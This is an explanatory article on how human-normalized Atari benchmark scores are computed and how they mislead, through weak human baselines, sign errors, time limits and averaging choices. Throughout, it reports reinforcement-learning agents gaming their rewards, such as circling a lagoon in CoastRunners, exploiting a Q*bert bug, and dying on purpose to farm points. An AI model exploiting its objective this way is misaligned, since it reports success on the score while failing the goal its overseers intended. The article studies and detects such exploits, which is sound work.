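# Human-normalized benchmark scores and the strategies they hide

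## What a human-normalized score is and how it can mislead

A human-normalized score expresses an AI system's result on a game or task as a fraction of what people achieve on it. Researchers use it mostly for video games, where 0% is the result of random button-pressing and 100% is the result of a human reference player. A result above 100% is usually called "superhuman". The score reflects how many points a system collected but not how it collected them.

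### Agents, rewards and game scores

The systems being scored are agents, programs that act in a game step by step. At each step, the agent receives an observation, typically the pixels on the screen, and picks an action such as "left" or "fire". Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one play of the game, from the start to game over or a time limit. Most game-playing agents learn their policy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent receives a number called the reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

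Most video games already keep score, so researchers usually set an agent's reward equal to the change in the game score. Shooting a ship worth 20 points, for example, earns a reward of 20. An agent trained this way gets no other information about the goal of the game, such as the manual or the fact that people generally want to win races.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The researchers wanted to test whether one algorithm could handle many different games, which raised the problem of how to combine the results. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that Pong scores run from −21 to 21, while Chopper Command scores run from 0 to 999,900. Even a perfect Pong score would barely affect a plain average of the two.

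Bellemare and colleagues examined one remedy, dividing each score by a random player's score, but it worked badly. In Freeway a random player scores close to zero, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became normalized scores in the thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent got a normalized score above 1. They also considered using human scores as a reference, but warned that people often play games without trying to maximize the score.

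### The formula and its first human baseline

The version that caught on uses both a random player and a human one:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints a table of reference scores, still in use, in which random play earns 1.7 points in Breakout and the human earns 30.5. An agent that averages 16.1 points gets (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 50%, and one that averages 59.3 gets 200%. The formula also works with negative scores. In Pong the random player gets −20.7 and the human 14.6, so a perfect 21 comes to 118%. Normalization gives every game the same 0% and 100% marks, but the maximum differs between games. With the table's values for Chopper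 Command, the top score is about 15,200%, so averages across games can still mislead.

This formula became standard after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, applied it to 49 Atari games. Their agent was the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network built at Google DeepMind that learned each game from the screen and the score. (During training they cut every gain to at most +1 and every loss to at most −1, so even here the agent was not maximizing quite the same quantity that the evaluation measured.)

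The human baseline in the denominator is the average score of one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester could not pause, save or reload. The game ran at its normal 60 frames per second with the sound off, so that the tester and the agent had the same information. DQN trained on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, before its 30 evaluation episodes of up to five minutes. The random player chose a new action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button.

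Mnih and colleagues then set the threshold for "human-level" at 75%, which DQN reached on 29 of the 49 games. This means covering three quarters of the distance between random play and one tester's average score after two hours of practice. That may be a reasonable threshold for comparing algorithms, but it is far below the best that people can do, and Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, doubted that the testers were top players.

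By 2019, two later DeepMind agents, R2D2 and MuZero, had exceeded 100% on 52 and 51 of a standard set of 57 Atari games, respectively. A year later, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent above the human baseline on all 57. The wording also became stronger. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, when defining its metrics, that scores above 1.0 "imply superhuman performance".

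### CoastRunners

The best-known counterexample comes from a boat-racing game. In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI released a platform that let agents play ordinary computer games through the screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. *Universe* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that web games store their scores in too many ways for the platform to read them from memory, so a neural network read the score from the screen, and that score became the agent's reward.

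One of the games OpenAI trained agents on was CoastRunners. Most people take its goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they included the game in an internal racing benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect "the informal goal of finishing the race".

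The trained agent never finished the race. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It also caught fire repeatedly, rammed other boats and drove in the wrong direction. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course normally.

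Clark and Amodei compared raw scores and didn't report a score for random play, but the formula still gives a minimum for the agent's human-normalized score. If people score $H$, the agent scores $1.2H$, and random play scores $R$, the human-normalized score is $(1.2H - R)/(H - R) = 1 + 0.2H/(H - R)$. This is at least 120% for any $R$ from zero up to, but not including, $H$, which would usually be read as superhuman racing.

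CoastRunners was a web game, and OpenAI used the game's own points as the reward instead of writing one. That scoring system worked well enough for people, who finish races whether or not they earn points for it. Later accounts have blurred these details. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward that designers add to guide learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists CoastRunners under Atari games.

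A stronger human baseline would not have revealed the problem either, because staying in the lagoon scores higher than any normal run of the course, even a champion's. OpenAI's post does not describe the human players or their instructions. If they were racing, as most people would, the 20% figure compares an agent collecting points with people trying to win a race, which is the situation Bellemare and colleagues had warned about.

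In CoastRunners, the score is the number of points from targets. The intended goal, which is what the designers of the game or benchmark meant a good score to show, is racing well. The agent's strategy was to drive in circles. A human-normalized score measures only the points, so it supports a conclusion about racing only as long as getting more points requires racing better. That stopped being true at the lagoon.

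Whether a loophole spoils a score depends on what the score is used to show. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use Atari games to test whether a learning algorithm can solve hard problems, it doesn't matter whether the agent used a loophole. From that point of view, a loophole is even a good sign, since the algorithm found a new way to reach the objective it was given. The CoastRunners algorithm was very good at maximizing the game's score, and learning to time those laps was presumably not trivial. But OpenAI had included the game to measure performance at racing, and the result was worthless for that purpose.

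### How score, goal and strategy come apart

Circling the lagoon is a score exploit, a way of earning points that does not serve the intended goal. Some exploits depend on a bug. OpenAI reported one from Gym Retro, its successor to Universe, in which an agent learned to slip through the walls of a level, move right and score higher. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In such cases the scoring rule may be fine, and the flaw is in the simulation.

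The designers of CoastRunners made its targets reappear, so the agent could repeat the same rewarded events instead of progressing, without exploiting a bug. Dharna and colleagues collect several loops of this kind. In one, researchers trained teams of agents on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some of those units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to hold off from killing them, wait for the shields to recover and then shoot the shields down again.

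NetHack, a dungeon game, shows why researchers accept such rewards. Its goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return with it, which happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for this learns nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there. Dharna and colleagues note that fixing a loop usually requires a new reward, while fixing a bug usually requires a change to the game. They concede that the boundary between these two kinds of exploit is fuzzy, because the reward and the game together define the task.

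An agent can also play a game as intended and still outscore people mainly because it reacts faster or receives better information. When OpenAI tested Universe on a version of Pong running at four times normal speed, its agent scored +17 and people scored −11. If random play scores −20.7 here, as in ordinary Pong, the agent's human-normalized score is 37.7 / 9.7, or 389%. Against the usual human reference of 14.6, from Pong at normal speed, the same +17 comes to 107%. Nearly all of the agent's apparent superiority therefore comes from people being unable to keep up at the higher speed. Information can also skew a comparison. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents the objects in the game and their attributes directly, while a person has to identify them from the picture. That is a sensible choice for studying how agents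 make decisions, but it makes comparison with human scores less fair.

Shortcuts are harder to see, because the points are honest and the play may look normal. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training game without being what the game is about, so the policy fails when the cue changes. Standard practice hides this. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* complains that researchers know agents latch onto the specifics of their environment, and yet evaluate them on the very environments they trained on. Emunds and colleagues cite earlier experiments with Seaquest, a submarine game, in which many agents did substantially worse after the experimenters removed the enemies. For a person that makes the game easier. (Shooting enemies also earns points, so a lower score in the simplified game is not enough to prove a shortcut; one has to look at what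 the agent does once the enemies are gone.)

Finally, a strategy can look wrong to experts and be right. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol on the fifth line of the board, although Go players learn to make that type of move on the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and the idea has since entered human play. Libratus, a program that beat top poker professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of one or two hundred dollars. Strong players had neglected such bets because they associated them with bad players, but many adopted them afterwards. In a milder case from DQN's own results, the agent learned to tunnel through the side of the Breakout wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and clear the bricks from the back.

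All of these strategies are alien, meaning that they differ in kind from what people do (or did at the time). Circling the lagoon is alien too, but it is also degenerate, since it scores well only because the measure fails to track the intended goal. In Go, winning is both the measure and the goal, so a legal move that wins the game isn't degenerate, however strange it looks. Telling the two kinds of strategy apart requires comparing the measure with the goal. The oddness of the play is not a reliable guide, and poker professionals who relied on instinct would have misclassified Libratus's bets.

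Krakovna and colleagues are more pessimistic about drawing this line. They place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead. They write that there is no objective way to distinguish between the two types of solution. This seems right if we have only the behavior and the score, but too strong if someone has written down what the score was supposed to show, ideally before watching the agent play. If the written goal was to stack the blocks, flipping one over doesn't meet it. Cases remain hard when the goal itself is vague. For example, a Seaquest agent that shoots enemies but never rescues a diver is playing one part of the game and ignoring another.

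Once the score has been recomputed against a sound baseline, each of these possibilities needs its own check. Tracing where the points came from and comparing the play with the rules reveals bugs and scoring loops. Limiting an agent to human reaction times and the information a human player has shows how much of its lead comes from strategy. Changing the game or the other players exposes shortcuts. Measuring how far the agent's play differs from human play identifies alien strategies, which someone then has to judge against the goal.

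## Recomputing the score and checking the human baseline

The first step in checking a human-normalized score is to recompute it. This requires the agent's average raw score in each game, the random and human scores, the time limit, and the way each episode started. Papers usually print most of these in an appendix. The arithmetic is easy, and sometimes a surprising percentage turns out to come from the baseline rather than the agent.

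### What normalization keeps

Suppose a policy plays $n$ episodes of one game and scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with average $\bar{x}$. Write $r$ for the random score and $h$ for the human score. The average of the normalized scores is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i-r}{h-r}=\frac{\bar{x}-r}{h-r}$$

Only $\bar{x}$ on the right-hand side depends on the policy, so two policies with the same average score in a game always get the same normalized score. In Breakout, a policy that scores 59.3 every time and one that alternates between 0 and 118.6 both get 200%. A policy that plays through the levels and one that collects its points in a single corner also get the same normalized score if their averages match.

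The rescaling does matter across games, because each extra point in a game adds $1/(G(h-r))$ to an average over $G$ games. If the human barely outscored random play, $h-r$ is small and that game can dominate the average.

### Video Pinball and Double Dunk

This happened in Video Pinball. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, print the raw scores for DQN alongside those for their own agent, Double DQN, which corrects DQN's habit of overestimating how good its actions are. Random play earns 16,256.9 points in Video Pinball and the human tester 17,297.6. DQN earned 42,684.1, so its normalized score is

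$$\frac{42{,}684.1-16{,}256.9}{17{,}297.6-16{,}256.9}=\frac{26{,}427.2}{1{,}040.7}\approx 2{,}539\%$$

DQN scored about two and a half times as many points as the tester, which is a good result. Its human-normalized score is about ten times that ratio because the tester scored only 6% more than random button-pressing.

In that evaluation, each episode began with up to 30 "do nothing" actions to vary the starting position. Because the Atari emulator is completely deterministic, Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) wanted a harder test of how agents cope with unfamiliar positions. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* took 100 starting points per game from a professional's play and ran the agent from each one until the game ended or 30 minutes had passed, including the time the human had already played. Only points earned after the starting point counted. Under these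 "human starts", DQN's median score over 49 games fell from 93.5% to 47.5%, even though the time limit was longer, and in seven games it scored below random play.

Human starts also invalidated the Video Pinball baseline. Random play now earns 20,452.0 and the human 15,641.1, so the denominator is −4,810.9. Double DQN scored 148,883.6, for which the formula gives −2,670%, and a higher score would make the result more negative. van Hasselt and colleagues list +2,669.60%, which requires an absolute value around the denominator that their printed formula lacks. DQN's entry confirms this, because DQN scored slightly below random play and the table lists −4.65% where the formula gives +4.65%. Nair and colleagues left the game out of their main chart because the human scored below random play, but their appendix lists their agent at 1,904.86%, which also requires an absolute value.

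Taking the absolute value keeps better agents above worse ones, but the score is no longer a fraction of human performance. A score of 100% means the agent beat random play by as much as the human fell short of it.

Double Dunk, a basketball game, has a positive but tiny denominator. The game score is the player's points minus the opponent's. Under human starts, random play loses by 16.0 and the human loses by 14.4, so the gap is 1.6 points and every point is worth 62.5 percentage points. DQN lost by 21.6 and got −350%. Double DQN lost by 6.4 and got 600%. A tuned version of Double DQN got 981% while still losing by an average of 0.3 points.

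| Game and start | Random | Human | Human − random | Double DQN | By the formula | As listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball, "do nothing" start | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 1,040.7 | 70,009.0 | 5,165% | 5,165% |
| Video Pinball, human start | 20,452.0 | 15,641.1 | −4,810.9 | 148,883.6 | −2,670% | 2,670% |
| Double Dunk, "do nothing" start | −18.6 | −15.5 | 3.1 | −6.3 | 397% | 397% |
| Double Dunk, human start | −16.0 | −14.4 | 1.6 | −6.4 | 600% | 600% |

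One such game can change a headline number. The tuned Double DQN has a mean of 475.2% over 49 games, with Video Pinball at 7,220.5%. Without Video Pinball, the mean is about 335%. With the sign that the formula gives, it is about 180%. (The median hardly notices: flipping the sign moves it from 116.7% to 112.6%.)

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports the same raw Video Pinball score for the same agent as 2,351.6%, which is the agent's score divided by the human's, with the random-play score set to zero. So a raw score of about 367,824 can become −7,220%, 7,220% or 2,352%, depending on the convention. Using 7,220% instead of 2,352% raises this agent's mean over 57 games by 85 percentage points.

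It's best to compute $h-r$ for every game before looking at any percentages. If the difference is negative, the game has no meaningful human-normalized score. If it is small compared with the range of agents' scores, the raw scores are more informative.

### Which human scores?

Papers use two different sets of human scores and credit both to Mnih and colleagues. *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 9.3 for Pong and 6,875 for Alien, which match the tables of van Hasselt and colleagues. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* uses 14.6 and 7,127.7, which match those of Wang and colleagues. A perfect score of 21 in Pong is 139% with the first set and 118% with the second.

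The difference is larger in other games. The human score in Boxing is either 4.3 or 12.1, so DQN's 71.8 points normalize to either 1,708% or 598%. In Ms. Pac-Man, the human score drops from 15,693.4 to 6,951.6, which raises DQN from 13% to 30%. Longer episodes can't explain that drop, though they might explain why the human score in Enduro, a driving game, rises from 309.6 to 860.5. Normalized scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same human scores, and citing the same source doesn't guarantee that.

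Some games have even weaker references. *ANO* (2026), which proposes a training method, normalizes Elevator Action, Carnival and Air Raid with human scores of 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000, taken from an earlier paper. Numbers this round look more like estimates than averages of real play. *ANO* also uses a random score of 0 for Elevator Action, but *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists a random agent at 4,387 in that game under its own settings. With *ANO*'s references, that agent would score 146% of human performance.

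### World records as the baseline

Even with consistent numbers, the usual baseline is one tester after two hours of practice. Toromanoff and colleagues collected the human world records for 58 Atari games from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video-game records, and put them through the usual formula. The median record came to about 4,400% and the mean to 99,300%. Rainbow, a DeepMind agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. (Video Pinball distorts this mean too. Its record of 89,218,328 points accounts for roughly 79,000 of the 99,300 percentage points.)

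They then replaced the tester's score in the denominator with the world record. Rainbow's published results had a median of 4.2% on this scale, so in half of the games it had covered about 4% or less of the distance from random play to the best human play. Rainbow beat the record in two games. On the same scale, DQN's 2,539% in Video Pinball becomes 0.03%.

World records have their own problems as a baseline. A record is the best of many attempts by many people, while an agent's score is usually an average over episodes, so an agent could occasionally match the record and still score well below 100%. Toromanoff and colleagues had to extrapolate some records from other quantities, such as the distance driven in Enduro, and found none for Double Dunk, Elevator Action or Tennis. In Pong and Boxing the record is the maximum possible score, so an agent can equal it but not beat it. The record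 is still clearly more relevant than the tester's score to the claim that an agent plays better than any person.

Later agents have come much closer to the human world records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* puts Agent57's mean at 125.9% of the records and GDI-H³'s at 154.3%. A few enormous scores can pull up this mean as well, so these figures don't show that either agent beats the record in a typical game. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) gives a count instead. Its agent, LBC, surpassed the human world record in 24 of the 57 standard games after training on a billion frames.

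*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares agents by their mean on the world-record scale, with each game capped at 200% so that no single one can dominate. LBC had 76.67%, and no agent had passed 80% as of August 2025. By the usual human-normalized mean, LBC is at more than 10,000%. (Even this number needs checking, as Fan and colleagues give 10,077.52% and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* gives 11,236%.)

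### Time limits and other settings

Players set the world records over several hours, so in many games agents stopped after 5 or 30 minutes could not match them. In some games a competent agent never dies, and its score keeps growing for as long as the experimenters let it play. Toromanoff and colleagues give Atlantis and Enduro as examples, where an agent earns about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in 5.

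Mnih and colleagues stopped both DQN and the human tester at five minutes, but many later evaluations ran for 30. Normalizing a 30-minute agent score by a five-minute human score can greatly inflate the result. In Atlantis, Double DQN earned 64,758 points in five minutes, a normalized score of 321%. An agent that played no better but kept up this rate for 30 minutes would have 388,548 points and a normalized score of 2,322%.

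A time limit also hides differences between strong agents. Once they all survive to the end, they all score about as much as the time allows, and small differences between them are mostly noise. Toromanoff and colleagues found this in Atlantis and Video Pinball, where three leading agents had almost identical scores. But a known limit helps to catch mistakes. Toromanoff and colleagues considered one paper's reported Atlantis score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong because it seemed impossible to earn that many points in 30 minutes.

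Their own benchmark, SABER, lets an episode run for up to 100 hours but ends it after five minutes without any reward. The second rule exists because of a bug in Battle Zone that could leave the emulator stuck, so that more than 20 hours of random actions would neither score a point nor end the game. Under the SABER training procedure, Rainbow beat no world records with a five-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and three with no limit. An improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, beat four with no limit. In three games (Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids), Rainbow-IQN was still alive and scoring after 100 hours, whereas an equally skilled person would have had to stop and sleep.

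Long episodes can also run into the game's own limits. The score counter in Asterix rolls over at one million, which the emulator reports to the agent as a loss of a million points. Toromanoff and colleagues saw their agent's scores climb to a million and then jump around between zero and a million, even though it was playing almost perfectly. A weaker agent could therefore get a higher reported score. They advise checking for very large negative rewards, since no genuine reward in the 61 games they tested was below −1,000.

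Less visible settings matter as well. Retraining Rainbow under stricter rules lowered its median score from 4.20% to 2.61% of the world records. The new rules made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so that the agent couldn't rely on a memorized sequence. They also gave the agent all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones, and no longer ended a training episode when it lost a life. The drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules. The settings can therefore account for much of what looks like several years of progress.

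### Averaging across games

After checking each game's score, one still has to choose how to average the scores. This choice matters most when a few scores are huge, as in these eight games from the tuned Double DQN's results under human starts: Montezuma's Revenge 0.4%, Ms. Pac-Man 6.9%, Seaquest 35.5%, Q*bert 91.1%, Pong 110.8%, Space Invaders 190.8%, Breakout 1,396.6% and Video Pinball 7,220.5%.

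The mean of these is 1,132%, more than the agent got in six of the eight games. The median, halfway between Q*bert and Pong, is 101%. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here the remaining games are Seaquest, Q*bert, Pong and Space Invaders, and their average is 107%. A fourth option is to cap each score at 100% before taking the mean, as Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues did for Agent57. This gives 67%.

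The table shows how each average changes if the agent doubles its normalized score in Space Invaders, or if it instead raises its normalized scores in its two worst games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, to 35%.

| Average | Original scores | Space Invaders doubles | Two worst games rise to 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,132% | 1,155% | 1,139% |
| Median | 101% | 101% | 101% |
| Interquartile mean | 107% | 155% | 107% |
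| Capped mean | 67% | 67% | 75% |

The interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median and, unlike the mean, excludes Video Pinball. But neither the interquartile mean nor the median reflects the progress on the two hardest games, which is arguably the more interesting improvement. The capped mean does reflect that progress, and it reaches 100% only if the agent reaches the human baseline in every game, but it doesn't measure any improvement above the baseline.

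No single average is enough. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* recommends giving both the mean and the median, and warns that researchers can raise the median by tuning their algorithm for the games near the middle. *ANO* reports the interquartile mean, mean, median and standard deviation. The choice of average can determine whether an agent looks superhuman. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a mean of 162% and a median of 77% over 26 games, so its agent is well above the human baseline on average but below it in most games. A paper that makes a claim about human performance should print the scores for individual games, because they settle such questions.

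### Building a better human baseline

Some recent guidance on human baselines comes from outside games. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also report statistics on the participants' performance, the testing conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Those without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible and offer another point of reference.

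The usual Atari baseline is weak by these standards, mainly because it comes from a single participant. Recording more episodes from one person doesn't show how much other people's scores would differ.

A rough calculation shows how many people a game baseline needs. If players' average scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the baseline is the mean of $n$ players, its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Since the normalized score has $h-r$ in the denominator, its relative error is approximately

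$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\,(h-r)}$$

Bringing the error down to 10% takes 25 players if $\sigma$ is half the gap between the human and random scores, and 400 if $\sigma$ is twice the gap. When the gap is small, a slight change in the human score can change the normalized score a lot. The two circulating human scores for Video Pinball, 17,297.6 and 17,667.9, differ by only 2%, but switching from the lower to the higher one cuts DQN's normalized score from 2,539% to 1,873%.

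The human baseline depends on how much the players have practiced, and no single amount of practice is correct. A plot of people's scores against hours of practice, with the agent's score marked on the curve, would be more useful than a single baseline. A reader could then see whether "superhuman" means better than a beginner or better than someone who has played for months.

Instructions and incentives matter because, as Bellemare and colleagues pointed out, people often don't play for points. Experimenters can tell participants to maximize the score and pay them by the point. In CoastRunners, people paid this way might well have found the lagoon. Where the score and the apparent goal of the game might diverge, it seems worth telling a second group to play normally. If the two groups get very different scores, the experimenters have learned something about the scoring before testing any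 agent.

An agent's percentile among human players is clearer than a comparison with their average score. "Better than 90% of players with 20 hours of practice" is much more informative than "200% of human performance". A percentile is also harder to inflate, because an agent that beats every player by a factor of 50 gets the same 100th percentile as one that beats them all narrowly.

None of this shows how an agent got its points. Replacing $h$ with a stronger baseline $w$ multiplies every policy's normalized score in that game by the same constant, $(h-r)/(w-r)$. In Breakout, replacing the tester's 30.5 points with the world record of 864 divides every normalized score by about 30. An agent that averages 401.2 points falls from 1,387% to 46%, whether it tunnels behind the wall or clears the bricks row by row.

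## Tracing where the points come from in Atari games

The second check is to take the score apart. A game score is a running total, so anyone who can run the agent can log every change to it, along with the time, the level, the agent's position and the number of lives left. If event $e$ pays $v_e$ points and happens $n_e$ times, the score is

$$S = \sum_e n_e v_e$$

Very different lists of events can add up to the same $S$, and so to the same human-normalized score. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a Pac-Man game in which a pill is worth 10 points and the ghosts are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 if Pac-Man eats them in succession. An agent can therefore earn 3,000 points from 300 pills or from four ghosts. The experimenters showed people videos of agents and asked which kind of points each agent favored,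 but anyone with a log of events can count the points of each kind directly.

The log should record the game's own points, not the reward used in training. If training clips every gain to +1, as DQN's did, the log would show the same reward for a ghost and a pill. Some agents don't train on the game's points at all. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which Atari agents trained on a learned estimate of the reward. In Private Eye, a detective game, the agent moved left and right below the window where a suspect was hiding, because it kept receiving learned reward for doing so. The game gave no points for this, so a human-normalized score would have exposed the problem. In most of the cases below, the game itself awards points for the agent's behavior.

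### Q*bert and a misleading mean

In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to change their color while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train agents on Q*bert and seven other Atari games. The method makes 798 random variants of a policy, plays one episode with each, and averages the best 50 to get the next policy. They trained three times on each game and tested each final policy in 30 episodes.

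One Q*bert policy collects some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the edge, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one, so it repeats this over and over. This scoring loop is within the rules. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let training episodes continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives, as this one did.

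Another policy exploits a bug by completing the first level and then jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game stays on the first level, the platforms start to blink, and the score rises rapidly, reaching nearly a million points by the time limit of 25,000 decisions (about 28 minutes of play). The researchers did not know why this happens.

They report this policy's score as 263,242 ± 433,050, where the second number is the standard deviation over the 30 test episodes. They also mention that 22 of the 30 episodes had a low score. These figures are enough to roughly reconstruct the results. Suppose the 22 low episodes all scored $a$ and the other eight all scored $b$. Then

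$$a + \tfrac{8}{30}(b-a) = 263{,}242 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (b-a)\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{30}\cdot\tfrac{22}{30}} = 433{,}050$$

which gives $b \approx 981{,}000$ and $a \approx 2{,}100$. (If they divided by 29 instead of 30 when computing the standard deviation, $a$ is about 6,500.) So probably no episode scored anywhere near 263,242. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, list a human average of 13,455 for Q*bert. The policy's mean is almost 20 times that, while its median is probably less than half of it.

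The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. The method's Q*bert score could therefore be reported as 20 times the human score, slightly above it, or below it, depending on the run.

The same experiments produced milder cases. Because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, large rewards strongly influenced what the agents learned. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit every bonus ship that crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that makes it invincible and then went to where enemies appear to collect points for each new one, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility had run out.

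### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge sends the player through a maze of rooms to collect keys and gems while avoiding traps. Random play earns points only about once in half a million steps, which made the game a standard test of exploration. Methods that do well on it have repeatedly found unexpected sources of points.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one game that scored 71,500 points. They started their agent just before the end of this recording, and moved the starting point back whenever the agent matched the recorded score often enough. The final agent scored 74,500 from the beginning of the game, mostly by following the demonstration and picking up more diamonds. But almost nine minutes in, it took a key that had reappeared after the agent had already used it, and went on by a different route. Salimans and Chen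 hadn't known that keys could reappear.

In *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge*, Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś (2018) used expert recordings to help train an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge. The agent ran into a bug that occasionally took its score above 100,000, and once to 804,900. They excluded these episodes from the agent's mean score of 27,052. If one episode in 100 had scored 804,900, including it would have raised the mean to about 34,800.

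*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports how often its search ended in an exploit. The algorithm keeps an archive of the game states it has reached, returns to one and takes random actions from there to find new ones. A second phase then trains a policy on the best sequences of actions. The search solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those 57 the highest-scoring sequence used a bug known as the "treasure room curse". The game normally moves the player to the next level after a short time in the treasure room, but a particular sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing.

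Ecoffet and colleagues removed these sequences before the second phase by discarding any that ended on a lower level than the highest one reached. This works because an agent that has triggered the curse can't leave its level. The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points, against 34,900 for human experts. A second version of Go-Explore, which could also use the level number and the agent's position, mostly avoided the problem because it prioritized exploring from the highest level it had reached.

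Dying can also help an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, where a death doesn't take away any points. In their 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues described losing a life as a waste of time because it only puts the player back where they entered the room. By 2021, one of their agents had learned to die on purpose to get past hazards or return to the entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, when a flaw in the Atari emulator stops the player from advancing to the next level. The team therefore ended this agent's episodes at the first death, which also meant that it no longer gained anything by dying on purpose.

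The search method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) found the most recent example, a bug that nobody had documented. In one room of each level, a skull rolls back and forth on a platform. If the agent jumps from the rope on the right while carrying a key and touches this platform, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the process forever.

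Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector for this. Whenever the agent earns points during the search, the detector compares a small patch of the screen with stored pictures of the room, then looks for a burst of movement near the rope in the last four frames. If it finds both, the search treats the agent as dead and continues from another state. When testing their final policies, they also discarded any episode with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, the pattern that the treasure room curse produces.

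Mhammedi and Cohan did allow the reappearing key. In some of their best policies, the agent walks back and forth between the first room and the one next to it, waiting for the key, instead of traveling to distant rooms for other keys. They call the key's reappearance a feature of the game and note that some levels require the first room's key more than once. This seems fair, although the loop they banned depends on the same feature.

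### Road Runner, Seaquest and Tennis

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and, according to *OCAtari* (2023), scores by eating seeds and steel shot along the road and by destroying the coyote. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment on Level 1, which makes them repeat part of the level. They earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. A human player would be unlikely to get stuck this way, since anyone who practices Level 2 eventually does better.

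A breakdown of points by type of event would not reveal this exploit, because good players also score by eating seeds. The log needs to show that the agent ate the same seeds at the same point on Level 1 twice, with a death in between.

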